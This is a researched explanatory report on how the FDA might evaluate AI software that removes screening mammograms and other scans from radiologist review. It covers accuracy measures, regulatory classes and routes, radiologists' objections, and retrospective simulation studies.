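# Evidence Standards for AI That Removes Scans from Radiologist Review

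## What software that removes scans from review does

A rule-out device is software that labels some medical scans negative and takes them off the radiologist's reading list, so no human reads them. Developers propose it mainly for screening, where clinics image large numbers of people without symptoms and find disease in very few. Most of the research concerns mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. Similar software exists for chest X-rays, tuberculosis screening and retinal photographs of people with diabetes.

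Nearly all other imaging software assists a radiologist who still looks at every scan and may notice the software's errors. When a rule-out device removes a scan, no radiologist looks at it to catch a mistake, so regulators must decide how much evidence, and what kind, a maker needs before it may sell the device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that decision, and its scientists have also written some of the main papers on how to measure what these devices do.

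### A mammogram with and without the software

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram and either clears it or recalls the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. The country performs about 40 million mammograms a year, according to *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, by the FDA scientists Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2025).

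Most recalls are false alarms. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,229 screening mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco. Radiologists recalled the woman after 9,892 of these exams, and 716 of the recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. For another 148 exams, radiologists cleared the woman but she was diagnosed with cancer within a year.

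A rule-out device analyzes X-ray images before a radiologist sees them. It computes a score that is higher when cancer is more likely, then compares it with a threshold set in advance. If the score is at or below the threshold, the software reports the exam as negative and the images never reach the radiologist's reading list. If the score is higher, a radiologist reads the exam and decides about recall as usual. Bernstein and colleagues used Mirai, an open-source deep-learning model whose score reflects the risk of cancer within one year.

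The threshold determines how much work the software removes. Bernstein and colleagues ran Mirai on their old exams and counted how many it would have removed from review. It would have removed 41,127 exams (36%) at a threshold of 0.05 and 85,220 (75%) at 0.20.

Statisticians call this way of combining two tests "believe the negative". *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026), whose FDA authors give their own views and not the agency's, contrasts it with "believe the positive", where a positive from either test is enough. Under "believe the negative", a recall needs a positive from both the software and the radiologist, so the removal step can take recalls away but never add one. This can spare a healthy woman a false alarm or leave another woman's cancer undiagnosed. The removal step cannot by itself find a tumour that the radiologist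 would have missed, so any gain in detection has to come from radiologists reading the remaining exams better than before.

### Marking, scoring, reordering and removing

Imaging software does several jobs that are easy to confuse. The simplest way to tell them apart is by what the radiologist still sees.

Marking software highlights parts of an image that may be abnormal, and the radiologist sees the whole exam with those marks on it. Such tools went on sale in the early 2000s, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The US regulation, reproduced in the *Medical image analyzer* entry of the policy archive ETO AGORA, specifies that makers do not intend these products to replace a qualified radiologist's review or to be used for triage.

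Scoring software estimates how suspicious a finding is. The radiologist sees both the exam and the estimate, and the federal definition in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to the clinician. Many products both mark and score findings. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists a combined category for software that helps find, locate and characterise lesions.

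Triage software reorders a radiologist's reading list by flagging scans that may be urgent, so that the radiologist opens them sooner. According to the FDA's product description, it passes on nothing else from its analysis of the image, so the radiologist sees every exam without marks. Under the regulation, as reproduced by the software consultancy Innolitics, such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". If the software misses an urgent scan, the radiologist still reads it in its normal turn.

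With removal, the radiologist sees nothing at all of the exams that the software has labelled negative.

One model could in principle do more than one of these jobs, since a suspicion score can be displayed on a screen or used to sort or shorten a list of scans. The products differ in their intended use, which is the purpose the maker declares. Petrick and colleagues explain that intended use helps determine the regulatory route and the evidence the maker must supply. Good results for software that sorts the list cannot be assumed to hold when the same software shortens it.

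The term "triage" has no settled meaning. Bernstein and colleagues use it for removing scans from review. The Berlin company Vara holds a European certificate for software that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, and calls this function "autonomous triage". The FDA, however, uses "triage" for devices that leave every scan for a radiologist to read.

### One reader or two

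A single radiologist reads each exam in the United States. Most organised European breast screening programmes use two, and removal means something different there.

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes Norway's national breast screening programme, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Two radiologists read each exam independently and score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either radiologist gives a score of 2 or higher, the exam goes to a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the woman. In 2024, out of every 1,000 women screened, 72 went to consensus, 32 came back for assessment and about 6 had cancer.

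Britain invites women for breast screening every three years and settles disagreements between readers by arbitration, a further reading that produces the final decision. Practice varies even within London. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined two centres there, one of which sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every exam that either reader wanted to recall.

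Under single reading, software that removes the radiologist's read removes the only read. Mastrianni and colleagues give this as a reason why future rule-out devices may need different performance measures from those now used for aids and triage tools. Under double reading, software can replace one of the two readers, so that a human still reads every exam. It can also sort exams into those that get one human reader and those that get two. Or it can remove an exam from both readers, and only this use makes it a rule-out device in the full sense. Hovda and colleagues think current European guidelines, and the EU's AI Act as they understand it, permit at most the replacement of one reader, though they think the rules might later allow software-only reading of low-risk exams.

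Mastrianni and colleagues point out that double reading makes it easier to run prospective studies of rule-out devices in Europe. But a study in which one human still reads every exam is weak evidence about exams that no human reads. Norwegian radiologists also have a lower recall rate (3.2% of women) than the San Francisco radiologists (8.7% of exams), so the software could remove many more false alarms in an American clinic.

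### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test labels positive, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test labels negative. To compute either, researchers must first determine who had the disease, and the method they use is called the reference standard.

For a positive case, the reference standard is usually a biopsy. Negative cases are harder to confirm because women whose mammograms look normal don't get biopsies, so researchers wait to see whether a cancer is diagnosed later. Bernstein and colleagues counted an exam as negative if 12 months of follow-up brought no diagnosis. Cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one are called interval cancers. A few were visible on the earlier images, but others had not yet grown enough to show.

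Measured sensitivity depends heavily on how long a study follows women after screening. Warren and colleagues followed 45,602 women for 39 months, long enough to include the next British screening round. In the part of their study with two human readers and arbitration, the readers caught about 326 of the 352 cancers that the original screening had found, 8 of 136 interval cancers, and 13 of 235 cancers found at the next round. The same readings give a sensitivity of 93% if only the first group is counted, 68% if interval cancers are added, and 48% if next-round cancers are added as well. A sensitivity figure is nearly meaningless without its follow-up period, and figures from studies with different periods are not comparable.

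A score turns into a yes or a no only at a threshold. Raising the threshold of a rule-out device makes it remove more exams, so its specificity rises and its sensitivity falls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole trade. It plots the true-positive rate, which is sensitivity, against the false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity, at every possible threshold *t*. In the notation of Mastrianni and colleagues:

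TPF(*t*) = 1 − F_D(*t*) and FPF(*t*) = 1 − F_N(*t*)

Here TPF and FPF are the true-positive and false-positive fractions, F_D(*t*) is the share of diseased patients who score *t* or less, and F_N(*t*) is the same share among patients without the disease. The curve for guesswork is a diagonal line, and the curve for a better test bows further above it. The area under the curve (AUC) runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect test. The American software whose results Fan and colleagues reanalysed had an AUC of 0.85. But a rule-out device operates at one point on its curve, so the AUC isn't enough to work out how many cancers it would remove from review.

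Predictive values start from the test result. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are right, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are right. For a rule-out device the NPV has an obvious appeal, because it answers the question a patient would ask: if the software has removed my scan, how likely is it that I am healthy? The trouble is that both values depend on prevalence, the share of people in the group who have the disease. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence π,

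NPV = Sp(1 − π) / [Sp(1 − π) + (1 − Se)π]

and when π is tiny, the second term in the bottom line almost vanishes whatever the sensitivity is.

### Ten thousand exams

Suppose 70 of 10,000 screening exams show cancer, a prevalence of 0.7%, as in the American data that Fan and colleagues reanalysed. The software removes 3,000 of these exams, including 2 that show cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
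|---|---|---|---|
| Removed unread | 2 | 2,998 | 3,000 |
| Sent to a radiologist | 68 | 6,932 | 7,000 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

The NPV is 2,998 out of 3,000, or 99.93%. That sounds close to perfect.

If a clinic removed 3,000 of the 10,000 exams at random, it should expect 21 of them to show cancer, which gives an NPV of 99.3%. Declaring all 10,000 exams normal without looking at any gives the same NPV. A flawless device would score 100%, only 0.7 percentage points higher, so an NPV above 99% in a screening population shows very little about whether a device works.

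Sensitivity distinguishes the software from the lottery much better. The software keeps 68 of the 70 cancers on the reading list, a sensitivity of 97.1%, and the lottery keeps 49, or 70%. Their specificities are nearly the same (30.2% and 30%) because both remove 3,000 exams and almost all exams are cancer-free. Mastrianni and colleagues give the share of patients whom a device removes as (1 − π)(1 − FPF) + π(1 − TPF). At the low prevalence typical of screening, this share is roughly the device's specificity, so specificity mostly measures how much the device reduces the workload.

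The same thing happened with real cancers in the San Francisco exams. At the threshold of 0.20, Mirai's NPV was 99.74%, but the removed exams included 223 of the dataset's 864 cancers, more than a quarter.

An NPV also depends on the proportion of patients who have the disease. Petrick and colleagues note that sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same when a study changes only that proportion. Suppose a clinic used the software from the example on patients of whom 10% had cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the NPV would fall to just under 99%, and about one in 96 patients whose scans were removed would have cancer, up from one in 1,500.

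Only exams with cancer test the software's safety, so a dataset of 10,000 exams with 70 cancers is small for this purpose. Two misses out of 70 are statistically compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 90% to 99.7%. At the lower end, the software would remove 7 cancers per 10,000 exams from review, rather than the 2 observed.

### Why remove scans, and what can go wrong

The argument for removal starts from the same low prevalence. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend nearly all their screening time on healthy women. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 60% rise in the workload of American academic radiologists between 2008 and 2020. Warren and colleagues put the British shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*,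 observe that double reading doubles the labour on exams that are mostly negative. They describe a Norwegian simulation on 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which software read first and passed only the high-risk exams to a radiologist. This cut human reading by about 70% but missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

It is less clear how much of radiologists' time this would free. The median time to read a screening mammogram in Norway is 25 seconds. Even allowing a minute per reading, Hovda and colleagues found that reading screening exams takes up only 9% of radiologists' work at Norwegian breast centres, or 6.5 person-years across the country. On those figures, removing 30% of exams from both readers' work would save about two person-years, less than 3% of radiologists' total work at these centres. The saving may be even smaller, since radiologists probably already read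 low-scoring exams fastest. Health systems with fewer available radiologists, or with three-dimensional imaging that takes longer to read, could gain more.

Reducing false recalls may be the better argument for removing scans from review. A false recall brings a healthy woman extra imaging, worry and sometimes a biopsy. In Norway, it also takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, as much as two radiologists together spend reading 30 exams at a minute each. At the cautious threshold of 0.05, Mirai would have removed 2,444 exams that had led to false recalls by the San Francisco radiologists, 27% of all their false recalls. At 0.20, it would have removed 5,803.

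However, removal harms the women whose cancers a radiologist would have caught. Radiologists also miss some of the cancers that the software would remove, so Bernstein and colleagues counted the two groups separately. At 0.05, the software would have removed 49 cancers. Radiologists had recalled the women in 30 of those cases and missed the cancer in the other 19. At 0.20, it would have removed 223 cancers, of which radiologists had caught 141 and missed 82.

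Other kinds of software can also contribute to a missed cancer, because a radiologist may too readily trust an image the software left unmarked. But that radiologist has opened the image and could have disagreed. If software removes the scan from review, the next chance to find the cancer comes when the woman notices a symptom or attends her next screen, two years later in Norway and three in Britain. The clinic may learn of the error late or never because, as Fan and colleagues note, women who are not recalled do not usually have follow-up exams.

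## How the FDA decides whether such software may be sold

A clinic may never find out that its software removed a cancer from review, so what the FDA requires before the software goes on sale matters a great deal. The agency generally starts with what the maker intends the software to do, then places it in a risk class. That class largely determines the route to market and the evidence the maker must submit.

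### Intended use

A maker describes its software's intended use in a short statement that accompanies the FDA's decision letter. A typical statement is the one for Annalise Enterprise, a triage device for chest X-rays from the Australian company Annalise-AI. Under its clearance (FDA, 2025), the software may flag five findings, such as a collapsed lung, in patients aged 22 or older, for clinicians qualified to read chest X-rays. Its results are not intended "to rule out specific findings, or otherwise preclude clinical assessment" of the exam. The clearance of an earlier version, reproduced by Innolitics (2023), has almost the same wording. Saige-Q is a similar device for mammograms, and Innolitics reports that the radiologist still reviews each exam to the usual standard of care.

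A maker cannot avoid such limits by declaring one use and advertising another. Under section 860.7 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA also considers any conditions of use that the labelling or advertising suggests. If Annalise-AI promoted its software as a way to skip normal-looking X-rays, it would be promoting a new intended use, even if the software itself had not changed.

### Risk class and route

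The FDA sorts devices into three classes according to how much control they need. Class I devices, such as X-ray film, need only general controls, which include registration with the FDA, truthful labelling and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for a particular type of device. Mammography X-ray machines and most AI software for medical images are in class II. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which the maker must show directly that its own device is safe and effective. The breast transilluminator, which shines light through the breast to look for cancer, is in class III.

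Most makers of imaging software use the 510(k) route instead. They point to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale, and argue that theirs is substantially equivalent. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Under the FDA guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014), an equivalent device joins the predicate's class. A device the FDA finds not equivalent goes into class III.

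A new device of low or moderate risk can avoid class III through De Novo authorisation. The maker has to persuade the FDA that general and special controls are enough to keep the device safe and effective. If it succeeds, the FDA creates a new device type and writes special controls for it. Competitors can then use the device as a predicate for 510(k) clearance, as PRIA's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* (2026) explains in discussing a recent order on image-measuring software. Few makers use the De Novo route. Innolitics (2026) counted 86 FDA authorisations of AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, of which 84 were 510(k) clearances.

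The FDA can reclassify a type of device. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues traced the ancestry of 98 cleared radiology products in *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) and found that all six products that only mark suspicious areas descended from RapidScreen RS-2000, which had reached the market through premarket approval. In January 2020 the FDA moved such software for mammograms, chest X-rays and dental X-rays into class II (Ridley, *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*). Rule-out devices could conceivably follow the same path, with a strict first review and easier ones once regulators have some experience with them.

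### Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness

The law requires a De Novo or premarket approval applicant to show directly that there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. A 510(k) applicant in effect relies on the predicate for that assurance. Section 860.7, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Classification Procedures* still listed in July 2026, defines the terms.

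The FDA considers a device safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks and the evidence shows that it poses no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The agency considers it effective if the device gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population.

So the test allows a rule-out device to miss some cancers if its benefits are large enough, but it does not specify how much benefit justifies each missed cancer. At the cautious threshold in the San Francisco simulation, the software would have prevented about 81 false recalls for each cancer that radiologists had caught but the software would have removed from their review. Regulators would have to judge whether that benefit justifies the missed cancers.

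The benefits must also be health benefits. Fewer false alarms clearly qualify. Saving radiologists' time is less clearly a health benefit, since it helps patients only if the remaining exams are read sooner or better, or if the time goes into other care. A maker relying mainly on reduced workload would probably need to show that patients benefit in one of these ways.

The FDA may rely only on "valid scientific evidence" when deciding whether a device passes. The term covers not only well-controlled investigations but also partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. It excludes isolated case reports, random experience, unsupported opinion, and reports with too little detail to evaluate.

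The default is stricter for effectiveness, where the evidence should consist mainly of well-controlled investigations. Each investigation needs a clear objective, a sound way of choosing subjects, a comparison with a control, steps to limit bias among observers and analysts, and a description of the statistical methods. The FDA can accept other valid evidence if it considers that evidence sufficient. The statute, published by govinfo, allows this where qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the device will have the effect its maker claims.

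None of this requires a randomised trial. A study of stored mammograms could qualify, with the original radiologists' readings as the control, and a company that already sells a rule-out product in Europe could try to submit its experience there as evidence. But the evidence required can vary with the conditions of use and with how much experience people have with the device. The FDA can therefore ask for more evidence when software removes exams than when it reorders them, even if both products run the same model.

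### The existing classes of radiology software

The FDA has written special controls for several types of software that analyse radiology images. The table quotes the main ones from the Code of Federal Regulations as of August 2026.

| Regulation | What the software does | Wording on human review | What testing must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 892.2070 | Marks possible abnormalities | "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist" | Readers perform better with the software |
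| 21 CFR 892.2080 | Reorders the reading list (triage) | "operates in parallel with the standard of care" | Triage is effective, for instance because clinicians open urgent scans sooner |
| 21 CFR 892.2090 | Marks and characterises findings | "not intended as a replacement for a complete clinician's review" | Readers detect or diagnose better with the software |

The definition of triage software also includes the statement that the device does not remove cases from a reading queue. Makers repeat this in their own documents, and Annalise-AI goes further, specifying that its software will never lower an exam's existing priority.

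The special controls require the maker of triage software to describe its algorithm, fix its test protocol in advance and report how the software performs on its own. The test set must contain enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment, to give a confidence interval for each group. The label must warn of situations where the software may fail. For software that both marks and characterises findings, the readers in the study must also match the intended users in training, certification and experience.

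Much of this would carry over to a rule-out device, but the central test in each class would not, because both tests depend on someone reading the scan. Marking software has to improve a reader's performance, and triage software has to get urgent scans reviewed sooner. The FDA would therefore have to write a new central test, presumably about what happens to patients whose scans nobody reads.

### Why a rule-out device has no obvious equivalent

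A determined company might try to stretch one of these classes to fit its software, and the FDA has accepted some surprising equivalences before. Youssef and colleagues found that the maker of breast-cancer software had used OsteoDetect, which finds wrist fractures, as its predicate. The maker of software for detecting a collapsed lung later claimed equivalence to another fracture detector, and the maker of software for coronary artery disease claimed equivalence to a product for breast lesions. They argue that devices can meet the FDA's standard of substantial equivalence while doing quite different diagnostic work.

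In these cases, however, the disease or body part changed, and a clinician still reviewed the scans. Removing scans from review changes the intended use. The triage class covers only software that leaves every scan on the reading list, so a product that removes some falls outside the class, however accurate it is. The other classes in the table have similar barriers. Under the 510(k) rules, the maker would then have no predicate with the same intended use and would need De Novo classification or premarket approval.

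The choice between those two routes would depend on whether special controls could keep the risk moderate. In favor of De Novo, the FDA could require a high minimum sensitivity, restrict the device to certain patients and demand monitoring after sale, and it has already used that route for software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review. But a missed cancer can be fatal and no clinician would be there to catch it, so the agency could decide that only premarket approval gives enough assurance. De Novo looks somewhat more likely for a narrow screening use, though the FDA has not committed to either route.

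The first company to take rule-out software through De Novo will affect every company that follows. On 13 February 2018 the FDA put triage software into class II after a De Novo request from Viz.ai, and it later added the new device type to the regulations (FDA, 2020). All 67 triage devices that Youssef and colleagues found by October 2023 traced back to Viz.ai's product. If the first rule-out authorisation had weak special controls, dozens of later products could reach the market on the same terms.

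### The evidence behind cleared software

The usual evidence for triage software is a standalone test, in which the company runs the finished software on stored exams and compares its output with labels from radiologists who haven't seen that output. The company does not usually run a reader study, which tests how clinicians work with the software. Neither the 2023 Annalise clearance nor the clearance for BraveCX, another chest X-ray product described by Innolitics, mentions one. Software that marks or characterises findings often needs a reader study, because its maker has to show that readers do better with it.

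The test sets are modest. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory staff, lists a triage tool for collapsed lungs that the company Aidoc tested on 619 X-rays, of which 139 were positive. Aidoc tested a newer product, which looks for free abdominal gas on CT scans, with 394 cases from six American sites. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2025) gives a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 94.6%, against a target of more than 80% for each.

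A target of 80% is tolerable for triage because a radiologist still reads the scans that the software fails to flag, in the usual order. It would be very poor for removal. In the earlier example of 10,000 screening exams with 70 cancers, software with a sensitivity of 80% would remove 14 of the cancers from radiologist review.

Annalise made a fairly thorough submission for its triage software, which the FDA cleared in April 2025. The company tested the software on 3,252 adult chest X-rays, collected consecutively at four US hospital network sites and divided into four cohorts. At least two radiologists labelled each exam, and a third settled disagreements. The AUC was between 0.972 and 0.989 for each of the five findings.

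For collapsed lungs, the company reported results at five thresholds. At the lowest, the software flagged 97.1% of the positive exams (95% confidence interval 95.5% to 98.6%) and left 88.2% of the negative ones unflagged. At the highest, those figures were 90.7% and 96.7%. In a separate test on 303 positive exams, the software took an average of 42.3 seconds to process an exam and send its notification.

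These are good results for software that reorders a list. But if a hospital treated unflagged exams as normal, between 3% and 9% of collapsed lungs would go unread, depending on the threshold. A bigger problem is that the software looks for only five findings, and lung tumours are not among them. In triage, the missing flag does little harm because a radiologist still opens the X-ray and may see the tumour. A device that declares a chest X-ray normal would have to be tested against everything a radiologist should find there.

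The reference standard was also the opinion of radiologists looking at the same images. That is reasonable when the purpose is to bring visible findings to a radiologist sooner. But it cannot reveal disease that those radiologists missed, which matters a good deal in breast screening, as the interval cancers in the London study showed.

Annalise-AI had already used the same test data in three earlier submissions. Reusing data saves money and makes versions easier to compare. But developers who know how an older version scored may tune the next one to the same exams, even unintentionally. The FDA received the final submission on 17 April and cleared it on 23 April. According to the public summary, the software provides effective triage for brain CT scans. This text was apparently left over from another document, since the product analyzes only chest X-rays.

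Public summaries often have more serious gaps. Youssef and colleagues found that for 56 of their 98 products, the summary gave no information about how the company decided which test cases were truly positive. Another 27 referred to experts without giving their qualifications, and only seven used biopsy. Thirteen products had peer-reviewed publications, including two prospective randomised trials. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reported a larger study of 903 AI devices, 55.9% of which had clinical performance studies available at the time of clearance.

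### How many devices researchers tested on patient outcomes

Accuracy on stored exams does not show that a device benefits patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tried to determine how many of the AI devices the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025 had been tested for such a benefit. They searched the FDA's device database and an ACR catalogue, followed links from FDA summaries to the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and looked for publications in PubMed.

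The study found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%). Twelve had posted results, twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three (0.2% of all devices) had a trial whose main endpoint was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the registered trials. The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but the paper's breakdown counts four as retrospective.

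The figure of three is probably a little low. The search could have missed a trial if its registration number was missing from the FDA's page and its publication didn't use the device's name. The definition of a patient outcome was also strict, so a screening trial whose main result was the number of cancers detected would probably not have qualified. A missing publication also doesn't prove that the FDA saw no evidence, since companies submit material that the agency does not release. Even allowing generously for these gaps, only a tiny share of devices have public outcome data.

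In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Cajas Ordóñez stressed that 510(k) clearance shows that a device is equivalent to one already on sale, not that patients do better. The researchers propose prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, followed by outcome trials of at least 2,000. Studies of that size would be a large improvement for many products but far too small for a rule-out device in breast screening. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a study of 500 women would include three or four cancers, and a trial of 2,000 would include 14.

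### The 2020 workshop and the radiologists' objection

The FDA held a public workshop on the automation of radiology on 25 and 26 February 2020. According to the FDA's *Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Imaging* (2020), the workshop was to discuss software that automates the diagnostic workflow and software that guides staff as they take images. The agency wanted to hear about benefits and risks. The workshop took place on the main campus of the National Institutes of Health and was webcast (De Feo and Imani, *Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Imaging*, 2020).

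The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and the American College of Radiology (ACR) objected to much of what they heard. Their chairs wrote jointly to the FDA, asking it to hold off on pathways for autonomous software, including software that identifies normal exams. Oakes (2020) covered the letter that July in *Radiologists to FDA*, and Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* gives the fullest account.

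Their main worry was that algorithms often perform poorly outside the places where developers built them, because scanners, imaging protocols and patients vary. There was also no established way to make sure an algorithm kept working over time. They also argued that software replacing a physician should be as safe as the physician and able to use the patient's context and notice secondary findings. They thought such software was "a long way off".

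The point about variation is strong, and it poses a particular problem for screening. If a test set has 70 cancers spread evenly over five makes of mammography machine, each make contributes only 14, and one extra miss lowers the measured sensitivity for that make by about seven percentage points. A company can address this, but only with a much larger dataset than makers of triage software normally use.

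Secondary findings matter more for some exams than for others. A chest X-ray can show dozens of unrelated conditions, whereas radiologists read a screening mammogram mainly for breast cancer. Software with a narrow task therefore misses less on mammograms, which is one reason breast screening is a more plausible place to start than general chest imaging.

The letter also suggested that the FDA wait until supervised AI was in wide use and its safety and effectiveness were documented. The number of radiology devices authorised by the end of 2025, 1,059, suggests that the first condition was closer to being met. The second did not appear to be, because few of those devices had registered trials.

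Fleishon and Haffty, the two chairs, accepted some forms of autonomy and suggested starting with software that looks for chronic diseases, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, on scans taken for other reasons and sends the result to the care team. Such software can flag a finding that would otherwise be overlooked in a report. The radiologist still reads the scan, so an error usually leads to an unnecessary follow-up and doesn't change that reading.

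Neither society appears to have withdrawn the 2020 objection. In early 2026, the ACR sent the FDA a list of requests on a different matter, a petition to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review, according to a headline from AuntMinnie (2026).

### The position in December 2026

As far as public records show, the FDA had not authorised any radiology rule-out device by early December 2026. The August 2026 regulations contain no class for such devices. FDA scientists Mastrianni and colleagues still described them as a future prospect that year.

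The FDA could have recently authorised rule-out software without a matching regulation, because regulations can appear years after the decisions they reflect. The FDA authorised OsteoDetect in 2018, but the class it created entered the regulations in June 2025. For a De Novo authorisation of image-measuring software, the lag ran from February 2023 to June 2026. A rule-out authorisation would be notable for the industry, however, and none of the recent announcements or decisions describes one.

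In July 2026, for example, the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product called CXRDetectAI under the triage regulation (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). In September, it cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth that uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model adapted to this task. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the product as a detection aid that locates suspected abnormalities. The newest of these clearances, for software covering nine findings on abdominal and pelvic CT scans, is for "adjunctive triage" (Hall, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, 2026).

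Recent De Novo decisions have also kept clinicians involved. One product listed in Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) classifies brain-scan patterns associated with Parkinson's disease and related disorders, but only as a supplement to a neurologist's assessment. In May 2025 the FDA authorised Clairity's software, which estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from images. Mirai computes something similar, but the intended use of Clairity's software is quite different. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* (2025) notes that the product is not for detecting cancer or guiding the interpretation of exams.

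Aidoc's First Read goes a little further towards automation by analysing chest X-rays and drafting preliminary report text. The FDA has granted it a breakthrough device designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026), which gives the company closer contact with the agency during development and review but does not permit sale. The preliminary report is also only a draft for someone to check.

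The FDA does not appear to have issued guidance specifically on rule-out software. Its January 2026 guidance on clinical decision-support software explains which software functions are not legally medical devices. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, reports that the guidance may make room for language models in radiology. It does not exempt rule-out devices, because the statutory exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. The exclusion also requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently.

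A company planning a rule-out device can look to the general test in section 860.7 and to special controls written for other products. The FDA has not published a minimum for sensitivity or for the number of cancers in a study. Methods papers by FDA scientists give the most detailed public indications of how the agency might measure these devices, but they do not bind the agency.

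## Testing the software on exams radiologists have already read

Much of the published evidence on rule-out devices for mammography comes from retrospective simulation. Researchers run the software on exams that radiologists read years ago and work out what would have happened if nobody had read the ones it labels negative. The San Francisco figures from Bernstein and colleagues come from such a simulation.

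### How a simulation works

Researchers begin with archived screening exams for which they know whether the radiologist recalled the woman and whether she turned out to have cancer. They run the software on the stored images and choose a threshold. They count an exam that scores below the threshold as negative, whatever the radiologist decided. Every other exam keeps its original assessment, as *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022) specifies. The researchers then recalculate sensitivity and specificity using these revised decisions and compare them with the radiologists' results.

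Removing exams can only prevent recalls, so the comparison depends on the removed exams that had led to a recall. At the 0.20 threshold in San Francisco, these were 5,944 of the 85,220 removed exams, or about 5% of the whole dataset.

### The assumption that radiologists would read as before

The recalculation requires a reading for every exam left on the list, and only the old readings are available. So the researchers assume that radiologists would decide each remaining case exactly as they did when they had the full list to read. Fan and colleagues call this the assumption of consistent behavior.

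The assumption that radiologists would read the remaining exams as they did before probably doesn't hold exactly. The software removes mostly exams of healthy women, so cancer becomes more common among the exams that remain. In San Francisco, the share of exams with cancer would have risen from 0.76% to 1.1% at the threshold of 0.05, and to 2.2% at 0.20. Mastrianni and colleagues make the same assumption in their own calculations but consider it unlikely, because radiologists change how readily they recall women as prevalence changes. Measuring the size of that change requires a reader study.

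Whether the software would raise or lower the number of cancers caught can depend on how many previously missed cancers radiologists are assumed to catch with a shorter list. At the threshold of 0.05, the software would have removed 30 cancers that radiologists had caught and left on the list 129 that they had missed. If radiologists caught 30% of those 129, they would find about 39 more cancers, which would more than make up for the 30 lost. If they caught only 10%, they would find about 13 more, leaving a net loss of 17. At 0.20, the software would have removed 141 caught cancers and left only 66 missed ones on the list, so even catching all 66 would not make up for the loss. Bernstein and colleagues chose these percentages as illustrations, and nobody knows the true one. Radiologists who recall patients more readily would also produce more false alarms.

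### Why sensitivity can only fall and specificity can only rise

With the old readings held fixed, part of the result follows from arithmetic. Suppose an archive contains *D* exams with cancer and *N* without. Radiologists recalled the woman after *a* of the exams with cancer and *b* of the others. The software removes *x* of the *a* correct recalls and *y* of the *b* false ones. Then

sensitivity changes from *a*/*D* to (*a* − *x*)/*D*, a fall of *x*/*D*

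specificity changes from 1 − *b*/*N* to 1 − (*b* − *y*)/*N*, a rise of *y*/*N*

Since *x* and *y* are counts of exams, neither can be negative. Sensitivity therefore falls or stays the same, and specificity rises or stays the same, however good or bad the software is. The San Francisco exams follow the pattern:

| | Radiologists alone | With removal at 0.05 | With removal at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
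| Cancers recalled, out of 864 | 716 | 686 | 575 |
| False recalls, out of 113,365 | 9,176 | 6,732 | 3,373 |
| Sensitivity | 82.9% | 79.4% | 66.6% |
| Specificity | 91.9% | 94.1% | 97.0% |

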